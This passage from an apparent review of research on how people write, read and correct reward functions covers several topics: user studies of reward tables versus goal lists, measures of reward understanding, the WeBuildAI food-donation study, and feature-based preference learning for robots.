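Reward tables took more work than goal lists. Participants averaged 149 seconds on a table and 82 on a list, and they rated mental demand at 12.7 for tables and 9.4 for lists on a scale from 0 to 20. Thirteen of the fifteen said goals were easier. The differences are probably real, but the significance tests treat 45 answers from 15 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

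The participants also seem to have misjudged how well they were doing. They rated their performance at 14.2 with goal lists and 10.2 with reward tables. If high scores mean success, as the averages of 15 to 17 on the much easier video-choosing task suggest, people felt more successful with goal lists, which they got right less than half as often as reward tables. That would be a problem for anyone who judges whether an edit is correct by the editor's confidence.

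One possible remedy is not to ask non-experts for numbers at all. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a process that starts from a task described in ordinary language. A guided workflow turns the task's objectives into measurable outcomes, an algorithm selects some of them as the terms of a linear reward, and the person's preferences determine the weights. The person still has to say what matters, though, and the goal lists suggest that people can make mistakes at that step too. A good workflow would have to catch mistakes like listing "holding the suitcase" as an objective.

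### Whether reading is easier than writing

Rani and colleagues gave another 15 people a finished specification and asked which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly for 91 per cent of reward tables and 93 per cent of goal lists. The first group had written 47 per cent of tables correctly, so people may be much better at reading a reward function than writing one. If so, they might be good at spotting a fault in a learned reward function and bad at fixing it.

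Small samples do not fully explain the gap between writing and reading rewards. Counting each person as a single observation, the most cautious choice, gives 95 per cent intervals of roughly 25 to 70 per cent for writing and 67 to 98 per cent for reading, which barely overlap. The evidence for a gap is weaker in the follow-up with scores for facts only, where people wrote 67 per cent of rewards correctly, with an interval of about 42 to 85 per cent. Chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

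Guessing does not explain the gap either. Someone who picks a video at random is right one time in three. If participants who didn't know the answer picked at random, 87 per cent must have known it to produce the observed 91 per cent correct. If they could rule out one video before guessing, the figure would be 82 per cent.

The more serious problem is that the two tasks require different things. A reader who sees 50 points for ending the task with the suitcase at the drop-off can reject any video that ends with it somewhere else, without adding up any scores. A writer has to fill in the whole table so that no other behaviour scores higher than the intended one. For a fair comparison, the writers would have to choose among three tables for a given video, or the readers would have to draw the robot's path without being given options.

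The results for goal lists support this explanation. People chose the right video for 93 per cent of the lists but wrote only 18 per cent correctly in the main study, a larger gap than for rewards. Most of that gap disappeared when the videos improved, so it is weak evidence that goal lists are especially hard to write.

The 91 per cent result shows that people can recognise what a small, correct table leads to when they are given the alternatives. Showing people the rewards helped less in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which tested 124 participants using a strategy game. The study used two aids, a set of bars that broke down the agent's expected rewards by type and a saliency map, which highlights what the agent is attending to. Participants understood the agent significantly better than a control group only when they had both.

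### Four ways to measure understanding

A person who edits a reward function needs to know both what it contains and what behaviour it produces. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests for linear rewards that cover both kinds of knowledge.

In the free-response test, people explain in their own words how the robot makes decisions. Researchers turn each answer into a set of statements $H$, which includes the features the person named and which of any two features the person thinks weighs more. They compare it with the set $R$ of true statements about the robot's reward:

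$$\text{score} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}$$

The delivery robot's learned reward has weights of +1 on minutes, −2 on spills and −0.5 on battery use, so $R$ has six members: the three features and the three comparisons between the sizes of their weights. An owner who says that the reward depends on time and spills, and more on spills, identifies three of the six members and scores 0.5.

The second test, feature sub-selection, uses the same formula, but people choose from a list that includes features the robot ignores, and they assign relative weights. In the third, preference elicitation, people see several trajectories and try to pick the one the robot's reward ranks highest. Their score is the share they get right. The video-choosing task of Rani and colleagues was similar. In the last, best demonstration, people show the behaviour they think would earn the most reward, and the more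 reward they miss, the lower their score.

The first two tests have a serious limitation for studying corrections, because the formula compares only the order of the weights. The owner would score a spill at −5 and the robot scores it at −2, but both put spills first, minutes second and battery last. If the owner wrongly believed the robot already used −5, she would get a perfect score on the test but see no reason to edit the reward.

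The demonstration test is more sensitive to size, but the original formula, which divides the missed reward by the best possible reward, gives strange results when rewards are negative. If the best trajectory is worth −3 and a person demonstrates one worth −6, the score is 2, higher than the 1 for a perfect demonstration. A later version divides by the distance between the best and worst trajectories instead:

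$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

Here $\xi^*$ is the best trajectory, $\xi^H$ is the person's and $\xi^-$ is the worst. If the worst trajectory is worth −9, the same demonstration now scores 0.5.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tried the four tests on people and applied factor analysis to the scores, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The analysis found two components. One reflects how well a person's features and weights match the robot's, and the other reflects how well the behaviour matches. This fits the Hungry-Thirsty task, where experts knew every number in their own reward functions but still misjudged what the agent would do.

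### Simpler explanations and what they leave out

According to *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood reward functions less well and found them more work when the functions had more features. Showing people the reward function directly was effective whether it had few features or many, but giving them full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Grouping features into broader ones helped people understand the reward function better than any other method except showing it directly, and was associated with a lower workload when the function was complex.

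Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had an algorithm do the grouping. Their first domain was a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1, and the explanation was a map that divided the squares into one to eight coloured regions. The algorithm chose the regions to maximise

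$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

where $X$ is the square, $Y$ its reward and $Z$ its region. The first term is how many bits of information the region gives about the reward. The second, which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity, is how many bits it gives about the square, and $\beta$ sets the price of that detail. A map with one region has a complexity of 0 bits, and a map with five equal strips has log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

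Sanneman and colleagues measured how much information about reward a map loses. Their measure, distortion, is the mean squared error of the best guess at a square's reward from its region. If a region contains two squares worth 0.8 and 0.6, the best guess is 0.7 and the distortion is 0.01. If the squares are worth 1 and 0, the best guess is 0.5 and the distortion is 0.25. To separate distortion from complexity, they also made maps that grouped squares by something irrelevant, such as their column.

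Forty-five people gave usable answers about two grids, one where the rewards changed smoothly from square to square and one where they were random. They ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most, and rated their workload. On the random grid, greater distortion went with worse rankings (correlation −0.83) and worse paths (−0.68), and workload rose with complexity (0.53). On the smooth grid, distortion also went with worse understanding, but the correlation between complexity and workload was only 0.23, which could be due to chance. Sanneman and colleagues fitted one line to the workload data from both grids. On that line, going from one region to five equal strips raises the workload score from about 80 to 158.

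The design guarantees part of the link between distortion and understanding, because if a map gives two squares the same colour, nobody can tell from it which is worth more. The workload result is more informative, because people could have found the detailed maps just as easy to use.

In a second domain, where the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, distortion still went with worse rankings but had no reliable relation to path quality. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some people found the best path by luck even when the explanation was uninformative, just as someone can pick the right video out of three by luck. The explanation also appeared on a separate colour chart, so people had to translate it to the grid before they could plan a path, whereas in the first domain they could read the values off the grid squares.

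These participants were reading a reward function. Editing one through a simplified display would add a difficulty, because the display may merge numbers that need different corrections. Suppose the delivery robot subtracts 20 for a spill in a hospital corridor and 5 for one in the street, and the display shows a single entry for spills at the average, −12.5. An owner who thinks only of the street would find this too harsh. If she halves it and the system scales both numbers to match, the street penalty falls to 2.5, even though it was already at the 5 she wanted. The hospital penalty also falls to 10, which makes the robot less careful there.

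## The same people asked for weights and for choices

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study of food donations. Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to recipients such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had to pick a recipient for each donation and were unsure how to weigh need against driving time. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipients and staff how an algorithm should decide. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and an algorithm fitted a model to the answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules.

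Both the learned model and the written rule are reward functions that score possible recipients. Each donation is a separate decision, so participants did not have to consider how rewards add up over time, which many of the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty task got wrong. None of the participants had a background in programming.

Participants could revise the learned model only by answering more questions, not by editing its weights, and they could revise the written rule only by changing its scores. The study therefore compares correction by preference comparison with direct edits to a rule that participants had written themselves.

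### Building the two models

In the first session, a web application generated two recipients at random and the participant chose which should get the donation. Eight factors described each case: travel time, the number of clients served, local access to fresh food, median income, the poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, the number of donations in the past three months, and whether the food was a common or uncommon type. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud.

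Lee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to each person's answers using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but assumes normally distributed noise. Accuracy fell steadily as they added squares, products and higher powers of the factors. This is to be expected with so few answers, because a linear reward needs seven weights for seven numerical factors, and adding every square and product raises that to 35.

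The second session also took about an hour. Participants used printed cards and notes to assign points to the levels of each factor. The examples in the instructions ran from 0 to 30 points, but people could use any range. They then tried the rule on three to five generated pairs and adjusted the scores if they wished. Two people came back for another half hour to make further changes.

Writing a rule changed some participants' minds about what they wanted. After the second session, thirteen people answered another 50 to 100 comparison questions to retrain their learned models.

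Before the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, which Lee and colleagues used to test both models. A researcher then showed each person two sets of graphs, labelled Model X and Model Y, showing the points each model gave to every level of every factor. Both sets used the same scale, and the labels did not reveal which model was which. The researcher went through every pair for which the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's answer, working out the scores on paper. At the end, the participant chose the model that better represented their thinking.

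### Ten people chose the learned model

Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their written rule. With so few people, the share of a larger group who would prefer the learned model could be anywhere from about 42 to 85 per cent.

The learned models also did somewhat better on the 50 new comparisons. The table gives average accuracy for the 14 people who completed the test.

| Group | People | Learned model | Written rule |
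|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| Staff | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipients | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| All | 14 | 83% | 78% |

The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the written rule for three, with one tie. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which method is more accurate.

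The test also favoured the learned models, which had trained on dozens of questions in the same format, whereas participants had tried their written rules on five pairs at most. Many participants had retrained the learned model after writing the rule, so it reflected their latest thinking. The vote was not independent of the accuracy test, because before voting, participants saw every pair on which each model's answer had differed from theirs. A fairer design would have half the participants write their rule last.

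Individual results varied widely around the averages. One volunteer's learned model got only 56 per cent of the new comparisons right, barely better than guessing, while their written rule got 80 per cent. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate when people said they were applying their principles inconsistently. This volunteer's figures would make sense if their early answers were erratic but the later ones followed the written rule. Writing a rule may help most when someone has not yet decided what they want.

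One participant from a recipient organisation disagreed with judging the models by how well they predicted his choices. His learned model predicted 90 per cent of them and his written rule 76 per cent, but he chose the written rule. He thought that policy should come from principles, and he trusted the deliberate process of writing a rule more than his case-by-case answers. In his view, whenever the rule contradicted one of his choices, the choice could be the mistake.

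### What accuracy says about the weights

Predicting choices well is also a weak test of whether the weights are right. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that linear models with random weights predict outcomes better than real judges do. Much of the accuracy of such models comes from giving each predictor's weight the correct sign.

A small calculation shows how forgiving the test can be. Suppose the differences between two recipients are independent across factors and follow a normal distribution with the same spread for each. Two linear rewards then agree on a random pair with probability

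$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their two lists of weights. If a person weighs seven factors equally and a rule doubles one of the weights by mistake, the angle is 17 degrees and the two agree on about 90 per cent of pairs. A rule that ignores two of the seven factors completely still agrees on 82 per cent.

That is close to the 83 per cent the learned models averaged in the food study. Some of the models' errors probably came from people answering inconsistently, so the figure doesn't mean the weights were this bad. But it would be hard to tell from 50 random pairs whether a model had one important weight badly wrong. Pairs chosen to isolate that weight would show the error more clearly.

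### Why the rules and the choices differed

Some disagreements arose because the learned model could not represent what the person wanted. Many participants gave a factor non-monotonic scores. Several, for example, gave the most points to medium-sized organisations, but a linear reward can only favour larger or smaller ones throughout. Four of the five people who chose their written rule said it was better at weighing the factors that mattered and ignoring the rest. The learned model might, for instance, have added points steadily for size when the participant thought that was wrong.

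Neither more comparisons nor a direct edit to the weight on size would have fixed this, because a single weight on size can't produce a peak in the middle. The person would need a structural edit that gives medium-sized organisations their own feature. Lee and colleagues tried adding the square of each factor, which can produce a peak. This captured the shapes of people's preferences better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights.

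Thresholds cause the same difficulty. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) discuss interviews about who should get a donated kidney, in which some people considered only whether a patient had any dependants. For them, one dependant counts as much as four, but a linear reward that gives 5 points for one dependant gives 20 for four. Cousins and colleagues fit models that first transform each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then combine the results. These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier ones on kidney decisions, and people can read the rules they contain.

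Other disagreements in the food study seem to have come from the questions themselves. One staff member said that the pairs made her think about day-to-day operations, and her learned model favoured short journeys. Her written rule favoured recipients in poor areas, and when she compared it with the model, she said she had been thinking about an ideal allocation while writing scores. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

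Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations. One volunteer described writing scores as "robotic", but a participant from a recipient organisation found writing them easier because it removed emotion from the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out idealistic beliefs, while comparisons bring out beliefs that take account of emotions and practical constraints.

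This fits a large body of research, described by the psychologist Tversky, in which ways of asking about preferences that ought to be equivalent gave systematically different answers. He took this as support for the constructive view that people partly form their preferences while answering. If so, there may be no fixed set of weights against which to score both methods, and the staff member's two models could each reflect honest answers to a different question.

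People can also use each method to correct the other. In the first set of comparisons, one volunteer sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing the rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then answered new comparisons and checked whether that principle held up. A member of staff saw from other people's weights that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and she also began to question how much weight she gave it herself.

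### Stated and fitted weights in research on judgment

Psychologists fitted linear models to people's judgments for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, introduced a journal issue devoted mainly to a long paper on such models by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. The models allowed researchers to test whether people know how much weight they give each factor. Researchers call this knowledge self-insight and usually measure it by comparing the weights people state with weights fitted to their decisions.

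In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) describes such a test as two attempts to recover a model, one from the judge's decisions and one from the judge's own description. A mismatch between the two does not necessarily mean that the judge lacks insight. The fitted model may have the wrong form, as it did for people who preferred medium-sized organisations, or the questions may force judges who use thresholds to describe their judgments as fixed weights.

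People who struggle to state their weights may still recognise them. Reilly and Doherty (1992) studied this in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, using the judges' own weights and other people's. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised their stated policies no better than those researchers had fitted to their decisions.

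The doctors did not recognise their own statements more easily, which suggests that a stated policy is not automatically closer to how a person sees their own decisions. The comparison does not show whether they recognised both kinds of policy often or rarely.

The most detailed recent evidence is more favourable to stated weights. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to make 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two studies used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size and kitchen quality, and a third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue. Each study recruited 300 people. After choosing, participants stated how much weight they had given each attribute. To give the film choices a real consequence, the third study had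 participants watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. With such people excluded, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

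The participants seem to have known more than they could have worked out from their own choices. In further studies, other people saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for correct guesses about the weights, but they were less accurate than the participant. The participants also did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's awareness because they assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In the new studies, that model was the best fit for only 40 per cent of participants. The rest simplified, for instance by looking at only one attribute. Participants knew less about these shortcuts than about their weights, but those who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who did not.

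These results support asking people for weights, although close overall agreement can hide a serious error in one weight, as it did with the delivery robot's spill penalty. Morris and colleagues also found that stated and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed on average by 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and by 0.21 for films. These gaps are small for most purposes but large enough to reverse a close trade-off. For example, if the fitted weights on two attributes are 0.30 and 0.20, errors of 0.13 in opposite directions could make the stated weights 0.17 and 0.33. A person with this much insight could reliably say which attributes matter a lot and which hardly matter, but still misjudge how much of one to trade for another.

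Participants stated their weights right after making 100 choices, so they had fresh experience that an owner who opens a settings page months after training a robot would lack. The fitted weights also served as the standard of accuracy, as the new comparisons did in the food study. High agreement therefore means the two methods gave similar answers for these people, but both could still differ from what they would want after more thought.

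### Scores that depend on the range

Comparisons have an advantage when people state the importance of a factor without thinking about how much it varies. A score for a factor's importance has no fixed meaning unless people know the factor's range. In the food study, travel time ranged from 0 to 60 minutes or more, and time since the last donation ranged from 1 to 12 weeks, with a separate entry for recipients that had never received one.

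Suppose a participant assigns up to 30 points for a short drive and up to 15 for a long wait, with points changing evenly across each range. Each extra minute of driving then subtracts 30/60 = 0.5 points, and each extra week of waiting adds 15/11 = 1.36 points. One more week of waiting therefore offsets 2.7 more minutes of driving.

Suppose the organisation stops considering recipients more than 20 minutes away. If the participant still thinks of travel time as twice as important and keeps the 30 points, each extra minute of travel now subtracts 30/20 = 1.5 points. An extra week of waiting then offsets only 0.9 minutes of driving. To keep the original trade-off, the participant would have to cut the score for travel time to 10, even though their view of travel has not changed.

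The mistake can change who gets the food. Suppose recipient A is 5 minutes away and last received a donation 2 weeks ago, while recipient B is 15 minutes away and last received one 7 weeks ago. With the wide range, A gains 10 × 0.5 = 5 points for being closer and B gains 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 for waiting longer, so B wins. With the narrow range and the same 30 points, A wins by 15 points to 6.8.

A person comparing A with B sees 10 minutes and 5 weeks, and can answer without knowing either range. The algorithm that fits weights to the answers accounts for the units. But anyone reading the learned weights still has to take the ranges into account. Lee and colleagues scaled each factor from 0 to 1 and ranked the factors by weight, so each weight reflects a change across that factor's whole range. If they had set the upper limit for travel time at 20 minutes instead of 60, the same preferences would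 have produced a weight one third as large, and travel time might have ranked lower.

The simplest safeguard is to state the trade-off in real units. An interface could show the participant that, under the current scores, a driver would travel 2.7 minutes further to reach a recipient that had waited another week. The participant could then judge the trade-off without interpreting 30 points. This is similar to showing a comparison, but the participant still controls which number changes.

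Splitting a factor into parts creates a related problem, because it can raise the factor's total weight. A participant who thinks need and travel time matter equally might give 30 points to each. But the food study listed need as three separate factors: median income, the poverty rate and access to fresh food. A participant who thought each of these was moderately important and gave it 20 points would give need 60 points in total, twice as many as travel time.

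With comparisons, the person's choices determine the combined weight of the three factors, at least for recipients that are poor by all three measures. The algorithm may not be able to tell how to divide that weight among them, because areas with low incomes usually have high poverty rates. Lee and colleagues removed unlikely combinations, such as very high income with very high poverty, from the questions. Comparisons may also overweight need to some extent, since three lines about it on the screen could attract more attention than one.

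### Priorities about a whole rule

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that comparisons may also miss people's preferences about how a decision rule behaves overall, such as whether it spreads benefits evenly, because each question is about one decision.

They give an example with two donations and two recipients, a and b. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one donation. If she is asked who should get the first, she can't answer from that principle alone. If b gets the second donation, a should get the first, and if a gets the second, b should get the first. If she treats both possibilities alike, the two considerations cancel and her egalitarianism has no effect on her answer.

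Suppose she puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping her family, and her sister runs recipient a. In each comparison the equality considerations cancel out, so she favours a both times because of her sister. An algorithm that explains each choice separately, by the merits of that decision alone, infers that she cares only about family and gives both donations to a. By her own values, that outcome is worth 0.1, while giving one donation to each recipient is worth 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

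Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no algorithm can recover the weight on equality from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited answers or advance knowledge that the person might be egalitarian. The proof covers priorities that can push a choice in either direction, depending on what happens elsewhere, and do so with exactly equal strength.

Less extreme priorities do affect the answers, but an algorithm can misread them. Suppose someone wants a to receive 60 per cent of donations and b 40 per cent, and measures failure by the sum of the squared gaps from those targets:

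| Allocation of two donations | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|
| One each | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| Both to a | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| Both to b | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

If b gets the other donation, choosing a reduces the failure by 0.70. If a gets the other donation, choosing b reduces it by 0.30. A person who averages over the two possibilities therefore favours a in both comparisons. The algorithm learns to give everything to a, even though this is much worse, by the person's own measure, than giving one donation to each.

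The proof assumes that people give no special status to any of the ways the rest of the rule might behave. But someone correcting a system already in use may know well what it does. If she has seen every donation go to a, she will answer b, and that answer will reveal her egalitarianism.

But her answer is right only for the current behaviour. If an algorithm treats it as a general preference for b, the next version may send everything to b, and she will have to correct it in the other direction. Fitting the reward to old and new answers together would make these swings smaller, but the system still would not learn that she wants an even split.

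Changing a weight by hand would not help her either. A reward that scores each donation without a record of earlier ones has no weight for equality. She would need a structural edit that adds a feature, such as the number of donations each recipient has already received.

The food study had two features of this kind, the number of donations in the past three months and the time since the last one. A participant who wanted an even distribution could express that in a single comparison by choosing the recipient that had received less. Lee and colleagues combined 23 participants' models by a voting rule and ran the result on 1,760 past donations. It distributed food more evenly than human dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. Picking recipients at random gave an index of 32.

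The history features probably explain only part of the improvement. Dispatchers had tended to remember recently used organisations, and any algorithm that considered the whole list would have reduced that bias. Still, the example shows how a well-chosen feature can let people express a wish about the whole rule one decision at a time. But someone has to think of the feature first, and comparisons alone may not reveal that it is missing.

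Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities, in words or through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. An algorithm given the egalitarian's priority would not treat her family tie as her whole view. They leave the details to future work, but acknowledge that a priority stated in words can often be written mathematically in several reasonable ways, and that the person may not know which one she means.

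### Choices that people cannot settle

Flanigan and Si's other criticism concerns questions that demand a choice when the person has no clear preference. They distinguish indifference, where neither option has much in its favour, from conflict, where both do. Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. If $s^+$ is the evidence for the first option and $s^-$ the evidence for the second, it uses two quantities:

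$$r = s^+ + s^- \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

The person is indifferent if the total $r$ is below some threshold, and in conflict if the total is high enough to matter but the difference $\kappa$ is small compared with it.

Suppose the evidence for two recipients is 0.45 and 0.40 in one comparison, and 0.03 and 0.01 in another. The totals are 0.85 and 0.04, so a person might find the first choice very hard and care little about the second. But the differences are only 0.05 and 0.02. With the noise level that Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that people choose the recipient with more evidence 62 per cent of the time in the first comparison and 55 per cent in the second. An algorithm given only the choices could hardly tell which comparison was a dilemma and which was trivial.

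There is some evidence that people do feel torn. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or expressing discomfort, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. Eight people showed such signs on two or more comparisons. One person, choosing between a patient with a dependant and a patient who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

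The count may overstate the problem, because people who think aloud often hedge or correct themselves before reaching a firm answer. It also does not measure how often a forced answer would change on another day.

Flanigan and Si simulated people with known weights on five features to test how forced answers could affect a learned reward. When these people settled hard cases in ways the algorithm did not account for, such as answering at random or going by one feature, the learned weights were much worse on some measures and modestly worse on others. Letting them report that they were undecided made learning considerably faster, because such a report indicates that the evidence on the two sides is close or weak. However, the simulated people reported indecision according to a fixed formula, whereas real people might also use an "undecided" button to skip questions they could have answered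 with more thought.

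## Robot studies that ask which feature mattered

In the food study, people either wrote every score themselves or left every weight to an algorithm. In several robotics studies, the person instead says which part of the reward mattered, or shows which way the behaviour should change, and an algorithm works out the numbers. This division of work fits Morris and colleagues' finding that people who stated their weights outright were better at saying which attributes mattered than exactly how much they mattered.

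### A reason with every choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan had a simulated car learn a person's driving style from pairs of trajectories. The person chose the better trajectory in each pair, then said which feature was most responsible for the preference. The reward was a linear function of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane.

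The method keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights and updates it after each answer. It handles the choice with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. For the reason, it assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,|w_f|\,|\Delta\phi_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,|w_i|\,|\Delta\phi_i|)}$$

Here $\Delta\phi_f$ is how much the two trajectories differ in feature $f$, $w_f$ is that feature's weight, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person names the right feature. (The paper's main formula omits the absolute value around the weight, but its formula for estimating noise includes it. Without it, a heavily penalised feature would be the least likely answer.)

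This kind of answer can help distinguish the effects of spills and cobbled squares when the two always appear on the same routes. Suppose the delivery robot considers three rewards equally likely: −5 for spills alone, −5 for cobbles alone, and −2.5 for each. If its owner prefers a clean route to one with a spill and a cobbled square, her choice alone leaves the three equally likely. If she adds that the spill was the reason, and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of "spills alone" rises from 33 to 66 per cent and "cobbles alone" falls below 1 per cent. A second such answer raises "spills alone" to 80 per cent.

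The algorithm can learn very little about the size of the penalty from her reason. Under the formula, she would name the spill more than 99 per cent of the time whether the penalty is 5 or 10. The algorithm still has to work out the size from choices between avoiding spills and something else, such as saving time.

Basu and colleagues asked ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience, to answer 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. They learned one reward from each set and used each reward to plan a trajectory in ten new traffic situations. Participants preferred the trajectory based on the feature questions 74 per cent of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and balancing safety with efficiency.

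The feature question may not explain the whole advantage. Participants answered up to 40 questions with it and 20 without it, so the result shows an advantage per pair of trajectories, not per answer or per minute. The two methods also used different pairs. To make the feature question useful, the algorithm chose trajectories that differed in only a few features, and such pairs may be easier to compare.

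A pilot study estimated that people chose more reliably when comparisons included a question about which feature mattered, with a reliability of 5.65 against 1.6 for plain comparisons. If two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one 94 per cent of the time with the feature question and 69 per cent without it. Participants thought that naming a feature helped them compare, but a fair test would show two groups the same pairs and ask only one to name a feature.

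People could also say they did not know which feature mattered. In simulations with one true reward, this option raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 queries. But when the algorithm tried to predict "don't know" answers and avoid questions that would prompt them, it did about as badly as with no feature questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that their rule for choosing queries worked poorly with the more complicated model of the person.

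Asking people which feature mattered also requires features they can understand and notice. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *FARPLS* that a labelling interface built around features helped people notice more relevant details in robot trajectories.

### What people leave unmentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from the features that a person doesn't mention. If someone prefers one mushroom to another "because of its colour", a listener may infer that its weight did not matter. The algorithm applies this inference by swapping the mushrooms' weights to create a new comparison with the same answer. If five features go unmentioned and the mushrooms differ in all of them, one answer turns into 32 comparisons.

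The inference fails when people mention only their main reason. Suppose route C avoids a spill, saves 4 minutes and uses 4 percentage points less battery than route D. To the robot's owner, these advantages are worth 5, 4 and 2 points. She chooses C and mentions only the spill. The algorithm may then swap the two routes' times and battery use, and record that she would still choose C. But after the swap, C would be worth 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 compared with D, so she would choose D and the recorded comparison is false.

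Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. It would be riskier to assume that an unmentioned feature never matters and give it any possible value.

The mushrooms had six features, such as colour, smell and texture, with three possible values each. The researchers wrote six reward functions. Every feature mattered in two of them, three features mattered in another two, and only one feature mattered in the last two. The researchers recruited 36 people online, taught them to read the rewards and calculate a mushroom's score, and gave each person 30 pairs of mushrooms. A third of the participants only chose the better mushroom in each pair. Another third also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and the rest also described the important features in words.

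Rewards learned with descriptions were more accurate than those learned from plain comparisons after the same number of pairs. Accuracy is the probability that the learned reward assigns to the truly best mushrooms. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, because descriptions could then safely omit more features.

These participants were reporting on a reward they could read, not on their own tastes. They could see which features had a weight of zero, so a feature they left out was much more likely to be irrelevant. The study shows that people can translate a known reward into useful reasons, but not that they can find the reasons behind their own preferences, which is harder.

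The descriptions did not significantly increase time or frustration compared with plain comparisons, but judging every feature without describing the important ones increased both. With only 12 people in each group, a test of this kind reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate increase in either.

Peng and colleagues also used descriptions of flight preferences that other people had written for an earlier study. One person wrote "more stops good, but long length of stops bad", which names two features and gives the direction of each, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. GPT-4 reduced each description to a list of the features that mattered and dropped the directions. These lists still helped the algorithm learn an accurate reward from fewer examples. A system that kept the directions could use more of the information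 in the descriptions.

### Pairs that separate rival rewards

If two trajectories differ in only one important respect, a person's choice between them reveals the reason without a follow-up question. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build such pairs automatically in *CRED*. Their algorithm samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows the person the two trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. For people who write rewards by hand, He and Dragan used similar reasoning to choose environments.

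The algorithm also redesigns the environment. For the delivery robot, it could create a hypothetical town with a smooth cobbled street, where penalising spills and penalising cobbles would lead to different routes.

Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people from a university campus, who compared six pairs per task. In one task, a robot arm had to avoid electronics as it moved over a table. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads, and participants heard that grass might be less energy efficient. They also tried two simpler ways of choosing pairs. One used random trajectories in random environments. The other planned from the average of the current candidates in a fixed environment and added some random exploration.

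| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories | Average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with target, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with target, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages in correlation were statistically significant except over random trajectories in the table task. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with it.

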